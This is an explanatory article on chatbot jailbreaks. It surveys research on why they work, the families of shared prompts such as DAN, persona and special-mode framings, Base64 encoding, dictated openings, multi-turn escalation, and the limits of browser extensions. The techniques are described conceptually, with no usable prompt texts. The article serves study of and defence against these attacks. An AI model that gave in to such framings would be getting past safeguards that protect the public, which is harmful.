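# Jailbreak Prompts and Browser Tools for Consumer Chatbots: How They Work and How Long They Last

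## Jailbreaks and the safeguards of a consumer chatbot

A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a web page or app where a person types messages and a large language model writes the replies. A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text from vast amounts of it. The companies that run these chatbots (the vendors, here OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) want them to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Anything a vendor uses to that end, from training the model to banning accounts, is a safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the chatbot that gets past its safeguards. Many people who try one paste in a jailbreak prompt, a ready-made text that somebody else has shared, or install a small browser program advertised for the purpose.

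The term "jailbreak" was applied to phones before chatbots. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, it became widely known through Apple's iOS devices, whose owners altered the system to install software from outside Apple's store.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began sharing prompts meant to make it ignore its rules. The best known told ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character not bound by OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection was posted on 8 January 2023 to a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. Reworded versions began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord from 9 February. The collection covers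 only 14 sources, so the persona may be a little older.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Published definitions agree on the goal of a jailbreak but differ over which safeguards it must bypass. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that bypasses a system's safeguards and draws out what the system would normally refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for prompts that circumvent the model's refusal training. Under the narrower definition, a prompt succeeds once the model complies, even if a separate filter would then have blocked the answer. ChatGPT users face both the model and the filters, so the broader definition is more useful for consumer products.

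Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a Claude model that the company had briefly withdrawn, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour with a single method. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought that making any model fully jailbreak-proof was probably impossible.

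People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, who controls the input directly. In the kind of injection that worries companies most, a third party hides instructions in material that the chatbot processes for someone else. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, a guide hosted at the Belgian university KU Leuven, gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé so that the employer's screening software will pass it.

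Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap because they are defined by different criteria. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse) and an injection by its method (text that overrides an application's instructions because the model fails to separate trusted from untrusted input). Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, while coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no application instructions is only a jailbreak. Many jailbreak prompts do both, and Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among the tactics they found in jailbreak prompts.

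Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops refusing. This differs from jailbreaking a consumer chatbot because people run the model themselves, without the vendor's filters or accounts, and the developer can't patch their copy afterwards. Maple and colleagues exclude weight modification from their jailbreak benchmark. Deutschlandfunk reports that "freed" models that write phishing emails and malicious code now circulate on the darknet, but a buyer can learn little from such a model about what ChatGPT or Claude will do in a browser.

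### One message, from the browser to the server and back

When a user submits a question on the ChatGPT or Claude page, the browser sends the text to the vendor's servers, where the model runs, and displays the reply.

On the server, the vendor's software joins the message to the earlier conversation and to the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions for the chatbot. Users do not normally see the system prompt, though Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop people from extracting it. In principle, these instructions outrank the user's. *SoK* ranks the hard rules from training first, then the provider's system prompt, then the instructions of any developer who has built an app on the model, and then the user's message. But the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that the vendor's rules and the user's input are both just text to a chatbot, which has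 to weigh one against the other each time. Because the ranking is learned rather than enforced like a password check, a cleverly worded message can override it.

Whether a model answers prohibited questions depends heavily on its training. Shen and colleagues asked six models questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, without a jailbreak prompt. Dolly, an open model that had no training on human feedback, answered 85.7% of them. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answered 41.0%. On questions about illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered only 5.3%, compared with Dolly's 77.3%. The two models also differ in size, so training may not explain the whole gap. Refusal training has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released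 in July.

Alongside the model, vendors run safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of specially adapted Claude models that run at the same time, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can respond without refusing, for instance by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply away from spam. For Fable 5, it notified the user and sent the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a safety margin, it also set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which increases the number of false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

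Some classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Other systems scan the output of certain conversations and block it in real time. The most careful checks are slower. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers an OpenAI model that classifies content by reasoning through a written policy, and describes using small, fast classifiers to choose what this slower model examines. Some of that examination runs alongside the chat and intervenes later, when part of the answer may already be on the user's screen.

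The reply, or whatever has replaced it, then goes back to the browser, which displays it with any notice the vendor has attached. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* distinguishes a warning that content may violate its policies from a block on the response, and adds that OpenAI may also stop a user from sharing the chat. Some notices are unrelated to misuse, such as the banner Anthropic displayed during the 2024 US election to direct people with voting questions to an outside source.

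The last safeguard applies to accounts and can act long after a chat ends. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. Its human reviewers read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Penalties range from warnings to loss of the account, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how users can appeal. Trying to get around the filters can bring a warning whatever the user was asking for, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break its rules, which the company lifts after a period of good behaviour. The same prompt can therefore get different results on two accounts.

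Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025 and 35,000 appeals, of which 1,000 succeeded. For the second half of the year, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The success rate was about 3% in both periods. The totals cover violations of every kind, so they don't show how many bans were for jailbreaking.

### What runs on the server and what runs in the page

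| Safeguard | When it acts | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Every time the model writes | Vendor's servers, inside the model |
| Standing instructions | Throughout the conversation | Vendor's servers |
| Safety classifiers | On the request, during the answer, sometimes afterwards | Vendor's servers |
| Notices and warnings | When the page displays the result | The page, on a signal from the servers |
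| Account review | Across many conversations | Vendor's servers and staff |

Of a chatbot's safeguards, only the notices are in the browser, and they just display the result of a check that ran elsewhere. Maple and colleagues build their benchmark around an attacker who controls only the prompt and has no access to the weights, the system prompt or the model's inner workings. An ordinary chatbot user is in much the same position, but also controls the browser and so can change how the page looks. Deleting a warning from the page changes what that user sees but doesn't remove the flag on the server or change the account's record.

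### Attack success rate and its baseline

Researchers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A prompt that gets a forbidden answer 30 times in 100 tries has an ASR of 0.30. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it answered the question. When they asked how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, they counted a reply as a failure if it only explained what a botnet is.

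An ASR means little without a baseline, the success rate of the same questions with no jailbreak at all. Shen and colleagues took 30 questions in each of their 13 areas and combined them with 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, asking every combination five times. That makes 107,250 attempts per model. On GPT-3.5 the average ASR was 0.685. The plain questions, however, had already succeeded at a rate of 0.410, so the prompts added 0.275. Anyone who quotes the 0.685 alone credits the prompts with answers that GPT-3.5 was giving away for nothing. The average also hides very different results from one subject to the next:

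| Subject (GPT-3.5) | Without jailbreak prompt | With jailbreak prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.632 | +0.625 |
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | +0.464 |
| Legal opinion | 0.780 | 0.779 | −0.001 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 | −0.071 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.410 | 0.685 | +0.275 |

The jailbreak prompts made nearly all the difference in whether GPT-3.5 helped with fraud, but they hindered requests for political lobbying. The model wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but when asked through one of the jailbreak prompts, it stayed in its assigned character and replied that campaign emails were not part of its purpose.

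A baseline as high as 0.967 suggests that something is wrong with the questions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a similar set from another study, whose plain questions had succeeded at rates between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model. Many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. On questions like these, a high ASR largely reflects a chatbot answering appropriately.

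Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, because chatbots give varying answers to the same message and some studies count a question as a success if any attempt works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 0.01 and *K* is 392, the number of attempts one published method used, the result is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model with a reputation for caution. They asked plain questions 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the questions succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak's advantage over repeating plain questions was small.

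The judge, often another AI model, also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as the true success rate times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge correctly judges about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured ASR is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

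Maple and colleagues put the same 264 requests to each of eight open-weight models twice, once plain as a baseline and once rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Shen and colleagues found a much larger gap of 27.5 points, but the two studies used different questions, models and judging rules, so comparing them cannot show how much chatbots have improved. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions than to the plain ones. They suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Both studies tested models without the full set of safeguards around a consumer product, so neither measures how likely a prompt pasted into ChatGPT today is to work.

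## How jailbreak prompts work

A chatbot can often answer a question it refuses, because safety training teaches the model when to decline but the model keeps most of what it learned before. A jailbreak prompt therefore only has to prevent the refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Other researchers have since extended this explanation.

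### Why safety training leaves gaps

Developers first train a chatbot to continue text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. The finished chatbot therefore has several aims at once: to continue text plausibly, to do what the user asks and to stay safe.

These aims usually agree. Cases in which they conflict are called competing objectives, and a prompt can create one on purpose. One method that Wei and colleagues tested tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. Instruction training favours writing the opening because it is harmless. A refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening, so the habit of plausible continuation favours answering. Another method sets style rules that exclude the phrases models normally use to refuse. Eva Wolfangel describes a more everyday version to Deutschlandfunk, in which a user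 exploits a chatbot's instructions to be helpful and not to hurt people by claiming that a refusal would cause distress.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand a request that it never learned to refuse. This happens because pretraining covers many languages, file formats and codes, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters. GPT-4 learned Base64 in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form.

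To test the explanation, the researchers took 32 harmful requests that were the same as, or close to, ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used in safety testing. They put each request to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 using about 30 methods and labelled the answers by hand. For some of these methods, the table shows the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Method (2023 models) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
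|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Dictated opening | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Rules that exclude refusal phrases | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Popular role-play prompt from a sharing site | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Strongest combination of methods | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| At least one of 28 methods | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The baseline here is close to zero, unlike the 0.410 that Shen and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, so the models were refusing these requests without jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks account for most of the answers. Wei and colleagues also altered some methods to see which part mattered. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4's rate fell from 0.22 to 0.06. When they reversed the rules about refusal phrases, it fell from 0.25 to zero. The methods evidently worked for roughly the reason the theory gives, not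 just because the prompts were long or strange.

The bottom row needs more caution because it counts a request as answered if any of 28 methods succeeded, which is a generous standard for the same reason that 392 repeated attempts are. The strongest single combination is more informative. On 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, its success rate was 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude v1.3. The researchers graded only whether the answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate or useful.

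Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt in the test, and Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless request placed inside the same prompts. Claude remained vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak, as the Base64 and combination rows show, so the training had not fixed the underlying weakness.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem. They traced competing objectives partly to the training method. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, was trained with a penalty for drifting away from the original text predictor, which created some trade-off between safety and plausible continuation. Size can make mismatched generalization worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64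 requests, and its reply was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered.

This is still a hypothesis about commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both weaknesses and adds a third, lack of robustness, where safety training covers a subject but with so few examples that small changes to a request can get past it. This seems to differ only in degree from mismatched generalization, where the examples are missing altogether. The taxonomy also has a category for mixed attacks that combine several weaknesses, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that combined attacks did far better than most of the individual attacks in them.

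Measurements inside models give some support to the idea of competing objectives. If a prompt works by setting a model's aims against each other, the model should still register that the request is harmful, whereas it might not if the prompt exploits a gap in coverage. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones on the same topic, in open models from three families. Under role-play, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests as they read them, but the distinction was weaker just before the answer began, and the models stopped refusing. Reversing some of the internal changes that role-play had caused brought refusals back. So in these models, role-play weakened the link between registering the harm and refusing. The same test on encoded requests might well give a different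 result.

### The kinds of prompt that people share

Wei and colleagues built most of their attacks themselves. Shen and colleagues instead collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts and grouped them by how similar their text was. They scored the similarity of every pair, almost a million in all, using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups whose members had many links with one another.

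The result was 131 groups, about nine in ten of which contained fewer than nine prompts. Shen and colleagues named and described the 11 largest. Five of these show most of the range:

- **Persona.** The group that Shen and colleagues call "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its closest variants, which insist over and over that the character has no rules. They lean on competing objectives, because playing a role on request is something that instruction training rewards.
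- **Claimed special mode.** Prompts in the "Advanced" group claim that a developer setting has lifted the usual restrictions, and add other tactics such as false statements about what the model knows. They also lean on competing objectives. In terms of the ranking of instructions, an ordinary user's message is posing as one with higher authority.
- **Fictional setting.** The "Virtualization" prompts set up an imaginary world and place their other tactics inside it. The conflict is between writing the fiction as asked and refusing part of it. There may be some mismatched generalization too, if safety training included few harmful requests nested inside invented worlds.
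- **Paired opposite roles.** The "Opposite" prompts ask for two answers, a normal one and one from a character who always disagrees with it. Here the conflict is between refusing and completing the format, since a refusal in the normal voice still leaves the contrary voice to fill in.
- **Claimed exception.** The "Exception" prompts assert that the usual ethical rules don't apply to this particular conversation. They rely on competing objectives in a very plain form: the user states a new rule, and the model has to weigh it against its training.

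This matching of types of prompt to weaknesses applies Wei and colleagues' theory to Shen and colleagues' groups. Wei and colleagues made the match themselves for DAN, attributing its effectiveness to its dense instructions for playing the character and its demand that replies begin in a set way.

Almost all of this relies on competing objectives. None of the 11 largest groups is defined by codes or unusual formats, although these did well in Wei and colleagues' tests. A plausible reason is convenience, since anyone can add a question to a fixed persona prompt, whereas each new question has to be encoded separately. The public collection may therefore reflect what is easy to share more than what works best.

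Sorting by text groups prompts by wording rather than by idea. The name DAN is among the ten most characteristic keywords in four of the 11 groups, and a fifth group has a character whose name builds on it, so the same persona appears in several groups. A thoroughly reworded variant can also land in a different group from the original prompt. The figure of 131 is a count of text families at one chosen threshold, and the number of distinct ideas is probably much smaller.

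More recent work has tried to classify prompts by technique instead. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) builds a hierarchy of jailbreak techniques and refines it with evidence from a contest in which people attacked chatbots. It also reports that GPT-5 got better at detecting jailbreaks when its prompt included the classification.

### What a persona does to the model

Personas recur so often in jailbreak prompts that researchers have looked for them inside models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) treats the helpful assistant as one of many characters a language model can imitate, the one that training has made the default. The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The roles differed mainly in their distance from the default assistant, a dimension the paper calls the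 Assistant Axis.

They then gave the models 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful answers became much rarer. The models often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

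A role's distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful answers. Across the roles, distance correlated moderately (between 0.39 and 0.52) with harmful answers to a follow-up question. An angel and a demon are similarly far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers. Leaving the default character makes harmful behaviour possible, and the likelihood of that behaviour then depends a good deal on the character that replaces it.

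OpenAI researchers found a related signal in one of their own models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that responds strongly to jailbreak prompts involving a persona and less to other kinds, such as requests that pose as historical research or fiction. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random persona jailbreak activates the feature more than a random prompt from a comparison set. The score was 0.96 against harmless instructions and 0.93 against prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection that involved no jailbreak persona. The researchers call all 15,000 prompts they took from that collection jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues identified only 1,405. Many of the prompts in the second comparison were therefore presumably ordinary, which would make the test easier than if they were all jailbreaks.

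### Length and likeness to harmless role-play

The jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), 1.5 times the length of the ordinary prompts people shared in the same places. Among the 11 largest groups, the average ranges from 328 tokens, for a group whose prompts encourage amoral answers, to 1,122. The special-mode prompts in "Advanced" combine more tactics than the persona prompts in "Basic", so they are longer, averaging 934 tokens compared with 426. Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

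Length is still a poor filter. Jailbreak prompts are about 50% longer on average, but many harmless prompts are long too, because people paste essays, contracts and computer code into chatbots every day.

Meaning doesn't separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones much better. Shen and colleagues converted every prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and drew the result as a map. Most jailbreak prompts lay close to a region of ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that blocked everything in the region would stop many people who only wanted a dungeon master or a partner for practising a job interview, while one that let everything through would miss most of the jailbreaks. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless request inside a role-play prompt is an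 example of the first problem.

The internal feature that OpenAI found distinguishes persona jailbreaks from harmless text very well, but the harmless text in that test consisted of ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from a jailbreak anyway. A harder and more useful test would use innocent role-play as the harmless text.

A filter can also ignore the form of a prompt and check what the user wants or what the model has written. Classifiers that check the answer do the latter. They work equally well whether or not the role-play around a dangerous answer is innocent, but they have to recognise the danger in the answer itself. Wei and colleagues noted that a filter less capable than the model can fail here too. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 won't notice a harmful answer written in it.

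### From pasted texts to conversations

Most of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection are meant to work in a single message. A user can also begin with acceptable questions and move gradually towards the forbidden one, responding to whatever the chatbot says. By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Systematic measurements of how well this approach works on many commercial models are more recent.

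The largest in this section comes from the network company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that unfolded over several turns, a turn being one message from the user and the model's reply. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
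| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of the models were easier to jailbreak over several turns than with a single prompt, sometimes much easier. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, which shows that a low single-prompt rate does not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-prompt rates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Grok's results also differed greatly depending on whether it was set to reason before answering, and people using a product built on the model may not know which setting is on.

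Attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often over several turns than with a single prompt. An attacker with several turns could open with the best single prompt, so extra turns should never lower the success rate. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as in the requests or the prompts used to make them, and those differences could also explain some of the increase for other models.

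Extra turns also give the attacker extra chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing the components of multi-turn attacks, cautions that one method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. At GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate of 2.74%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 24% of the time, almost exactly its multi-turn rate. Real attempts are not independent, and a turn in a conversation is not a fresh attempt, so persuasion may still add something. But the ninefold increase from the single-prompt rate to the multi-turn rate isn't enough to establish whether it does.

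Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Role-play, which relies on the old idea of a persona, had the highest success rate across all models at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest at 20.04%. The choice of model mattered far more than the strategy. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

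Their figures are for the models as developers access them, without the filters and standing instructions of a consumer chatbot, and Cisco chose the prompts partly for being hard to resist. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. In July 2026, however, Digital Trends and others reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, and had obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected against a user who keeps trying long enough. The account doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so it is unclear how often persistence succeeds.

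The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harmful request, so it is very unlikely to be the chance of getting weapons advice out of ChatGPT.

Conversations can move a model away from its default character even when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues had AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. A reply's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on the previous reply's position. This is evidence against the idea that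 each turn moves the model a little further from its default, although the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far.

### How sophisticated real attempts are

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used 2.2 million real conversations to test whether attackers have to become ever cleverer, as longer prompts and multi-turn attacks suggest. About two million came from two large public collections of ordinary chats with language models. The rest included conversations from contests at the hacker convention DEF CON, where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave, and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their more unusual conversations.

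They used toxicity scores, which a program assigns to abusive or offensive language, to find jailbreaks automatically in so much text. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were toxic, as a failed one if only the user's were, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of the total. They then drew a sample of 103,981 from all the conversations, balanced across sources and types as far as the data allowed, and measured the complexity of the users' messages in 12 ways, including vocabulary, readability, predictability and how far a computer could compress the text.

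Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. With so many conversations, even trivial differences were statistically significant, so they measured the size of the differences with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group exceeds a random item from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means no tendency either way. Across 36 comparisons the average was 0.016. Only three exceeded 0.15, the threshold below which they treated a difference as negligible, and the largest was 0.20, for length. If we ignore ties, a delta of 0.20 means that a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation's messages 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

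The other two differences were in vocabulary, which was less varied in successful attempts, and in compressibility. Both correlate with length in Creo and colleagues' data, so all three may only reflect that successful attempts run somewhat longer. Attempts didn't become more complex over time in the one collection that covered a long enough period to check. Attempts from specialised communities also didn't differ much from the general public's.

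The main weakness of Creo and colleagues' method is that it uses toxicity to identify jailbreaks. It counts a user who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply as a successful jailbreaker, but counts someone who politely obtains instructions for malware as normal. They judged by outcomes because intentions are hard to measure, but toxicity captures only some of the outcomes that vendors worry about. The method is least suited to detecting gradual persuasion, since each message may be courteous and unremarkable. If such conversations were common in the data, most would be in the comparison group.

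The complexity measures have a similar limitation. They describe the surface of a text, and a prompt can express an ingenious idea in short, common words. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts are one and a half times as long as ordinary ones. This doesn't contradict the small difference here, because they looked at polished texts that people thought worth sharing, while Creo and colleagues looked at whatever users typed. Creo and colleagues' data support fairly well the limited claim that people who provoke toxic replies mostly do it in ordinary language, but the data can't show whether the rarer, more dangerous attempts are becoming more sophisticated.

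Other evidence suggests that age and ingenuity are poor guides to success. Shen and colleagues found that the most recent of their large groups of prompts were not necessarily the most effective, and role-play, the oldest idea in their collection, was still the most successful strategy in Cisco's multi-turn tests in 2026. Wei and colleagues' account helps explain how simple attacks can keep working. GPT-4 was vulnerable to a Base64 request that GPT-3.5 couldn't read, so improving the model had exposed it to a new attack that took no extra skill to send.

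Creo and colleagues think the limit they observed comes from people, perhaps from how much complexity a person can handle in writing. They name academic research as a possible source of attacks that exceed this limit. If researchers publish such attacks, ordinary users could copy them without understanding them. Automation could have the same effect. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive phrases in a request that an attack should disguise, and both GPT-4 and Claude could suggest disguises of their own.

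## What browser scripts and extensions can change

Instead of copying a jailbreak prompt from a forum into ChatGPT, some people install a small browser program that inserts one in a single click. Other programs supposedly deal with ChatGPT's warnings. Some of these programs are browser extensions, which can read and change the pages a user opens. Others are userscripts, which are smaller, often a single file, and change how one web page looks or behaves for that user. Most people who use userscripts run them through an extension called a userscript manager.

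### What a script may do on a page

A browser represents an open page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. On a chatbot's page, the text box and the send button are elements, and each message has its own. Google's guide for Chrome extension developers, *Content scripts*, explains that an extension can run scripts inside the page that read and change these elements and pass information back to the extension. An extension can therefore add a menu next to ChatGPT's text box, fill the box with saved text or copy an answer into a file.

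Chrome limits where extension scripts run and what they can access. Developers have to list the web addresses where their scripts run automatically, so a script written for ChatGPT won't run automatically on Claude's page unless the developer has listed that address too. By default, scripts run in what Google calls an isolated world, where they can access the page's elements but not the values that the page's own code keeps in memory. This prevents the script and the page's code from accidentally disrupting each other, but the script can still read the conversation because its text is in the page's elements.

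Userscripts are less restricted than ordinary extensions. Google's *browser.userScripts* explains that a userscript manager can run arbitrary code that the user supplies, whereas an ordinary extension has to come with its own code. Google also checks extensions before listing them in the Chrome Web Store, but nobody has to check a userscript copied from a forum. Userscripts are popular nonetheless. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that the manager Tampermonkey was one of the store's ten most-used extensions in July 2023, each of which had more than 10 million users.

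Chrome used to run userscripts only if the user had turned on Developer Mode, a single switch for the whole browser. With Developer Mode on, any newly installed extension that requested the userscript permission got it automatically, according to Lulejian (2025), *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing*. Since version 138, each extension has had its own switch, which is off for new installations. The notice beside this switch may be the only warning that someone installing a jailbreak script gets. It says the extension will be able to run code "which has not been reviewed by Google", according to Windows Report's *Chrome soon lets you enable or disable User Scripts Per Extension*.

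These tools work mainly on computers. In 2024, Chrome for phones did not support extensions (*Impact of Extensions on Browser Performance*, 2024). Desktop apps are less of an obstacle because many are web pages in their own window. In *Injectra*, Sun (2026) added code to all 38 such apps tested on a Mac.

### What a script cannot reach

The safeguards run on the vendor's servers, so a browser script can influence them only by sending messages, as a user would.

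*LLM-for-X* (Teufelberger, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets people question a chatbot while they work in another program, such as Microsoft Word. Its browser extension opens the ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral page in the background, puts the question in the text box, submits it and copies the answer back. The extension also adds text around the question, including the name of the program and an instruction to answer without comment. The chatbot receives a longer message than the user typed, but it is still an ordinary message from that user's account.

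An extension that inserts a jailbreak prompt doesn't make the prompt more effective. The server receives the same text the user could have pasted by hand, and the same training and filters apply to it.

Likewise, a script that damages the page does not alter the vendor's records. In the OpenAI forum thread *All chats are empty, and new ones aren't being generated*, Rui described a ChatGPT page on which every old conversation had gone blank, although the iOS app still displayed them all. Another member suspected an extension. A later poster disabled all extensions, reloaded the page and reported that the chats had come back.

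### Saved prompts, shared libraries and hidden notices

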